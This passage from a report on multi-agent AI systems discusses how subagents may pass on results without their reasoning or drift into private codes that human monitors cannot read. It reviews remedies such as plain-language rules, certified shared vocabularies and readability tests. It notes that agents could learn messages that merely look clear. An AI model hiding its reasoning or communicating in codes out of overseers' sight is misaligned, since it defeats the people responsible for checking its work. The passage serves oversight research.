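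All these findings concern single agents, but each subagent in a team can also reach a conclusion without writing down why. Dividing the work may make this more common. A 20-hour problem is too long for any current model to solve without writing, but 30 subtasks of 40 minutes each could all be short enough to solve this way. The agents would still pass on their results in messages, though perhaps without the reasoning behind them. However, the 40-minute figure comes from mathematics problems, and much of what agents do depends on web pages, files and test results that reach them as text.

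The findings on control are harder to apply to teams of subagents. UK AISI explicitly told its models what to omit, and a subagent gets nearly all its instructions from a coordinator, which may ask for a short report without the intermediate steps for ordinary reasons. Models also have difficulty controlling very long texts, but this may offer less protection when each agent writes only a little. Measuring the size of these effects would require testing whole teams.

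### Keeping the channel readable

The most direct response is to require agents to communicate in plain language and forbid them to exchange caches. A developer that did this would give up the research prototypes' gains in speed and accuracy, and would have to allow agents enough room to write. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' experiment, the budget that kept agents in English was 13 times as large as the one that led to codes. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor in *Monitoring Monitorability*, but it takes more computation. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for a table that a client will rely on, but they are harder to defend to a company whose competitors' agents work eight times as fast.

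Agents required to write in English may still use the same words differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes having all the agents apply a term to the same events and certifying the term only if their disagreement stays within a limit. In the twenty-company search, for example, each subagent could decide which items in the same sample filings count as research spending. Agents then base their decisions only on certified terms, and the system repeats the test later to detect changes in how they use them. This method reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models and by 72% to 96% in simulations.

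Even when agents agree with one another, people may not share their understanding, so a person should do the same exercise with the sample filings. Like a fixed form, a fixed vocabulary may leave no way to describe an unexpected problem. Allowing free text solves that, but it also means that meanings can drift again.

Developers could also test readability during training by regularly giving a sample of messages to people, and to a model that has not trained with the team, and asking what the receiver is supposed to do. These readers should see no earlier messages, since the GlossoGen results suggest that they might otherwise learn the code and miss the drift. At one minute per message, 1,000 messages would take a person about 17 hours. Developers would also have to be willing to discard a version that scored well on its tasks but whose messages had become unreadable. If they instead used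 the readers' verdicts as a reward, agents might learn to write messages that merely look clear.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to make models' reasoning easier to monitor without training on a monitor's verdicts. The method rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through compression. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage. Developers could try the same reward on messages between agents, but they would still need people to read the messages, because a private code can reveal as much about an agent's output as a clear sentence does.
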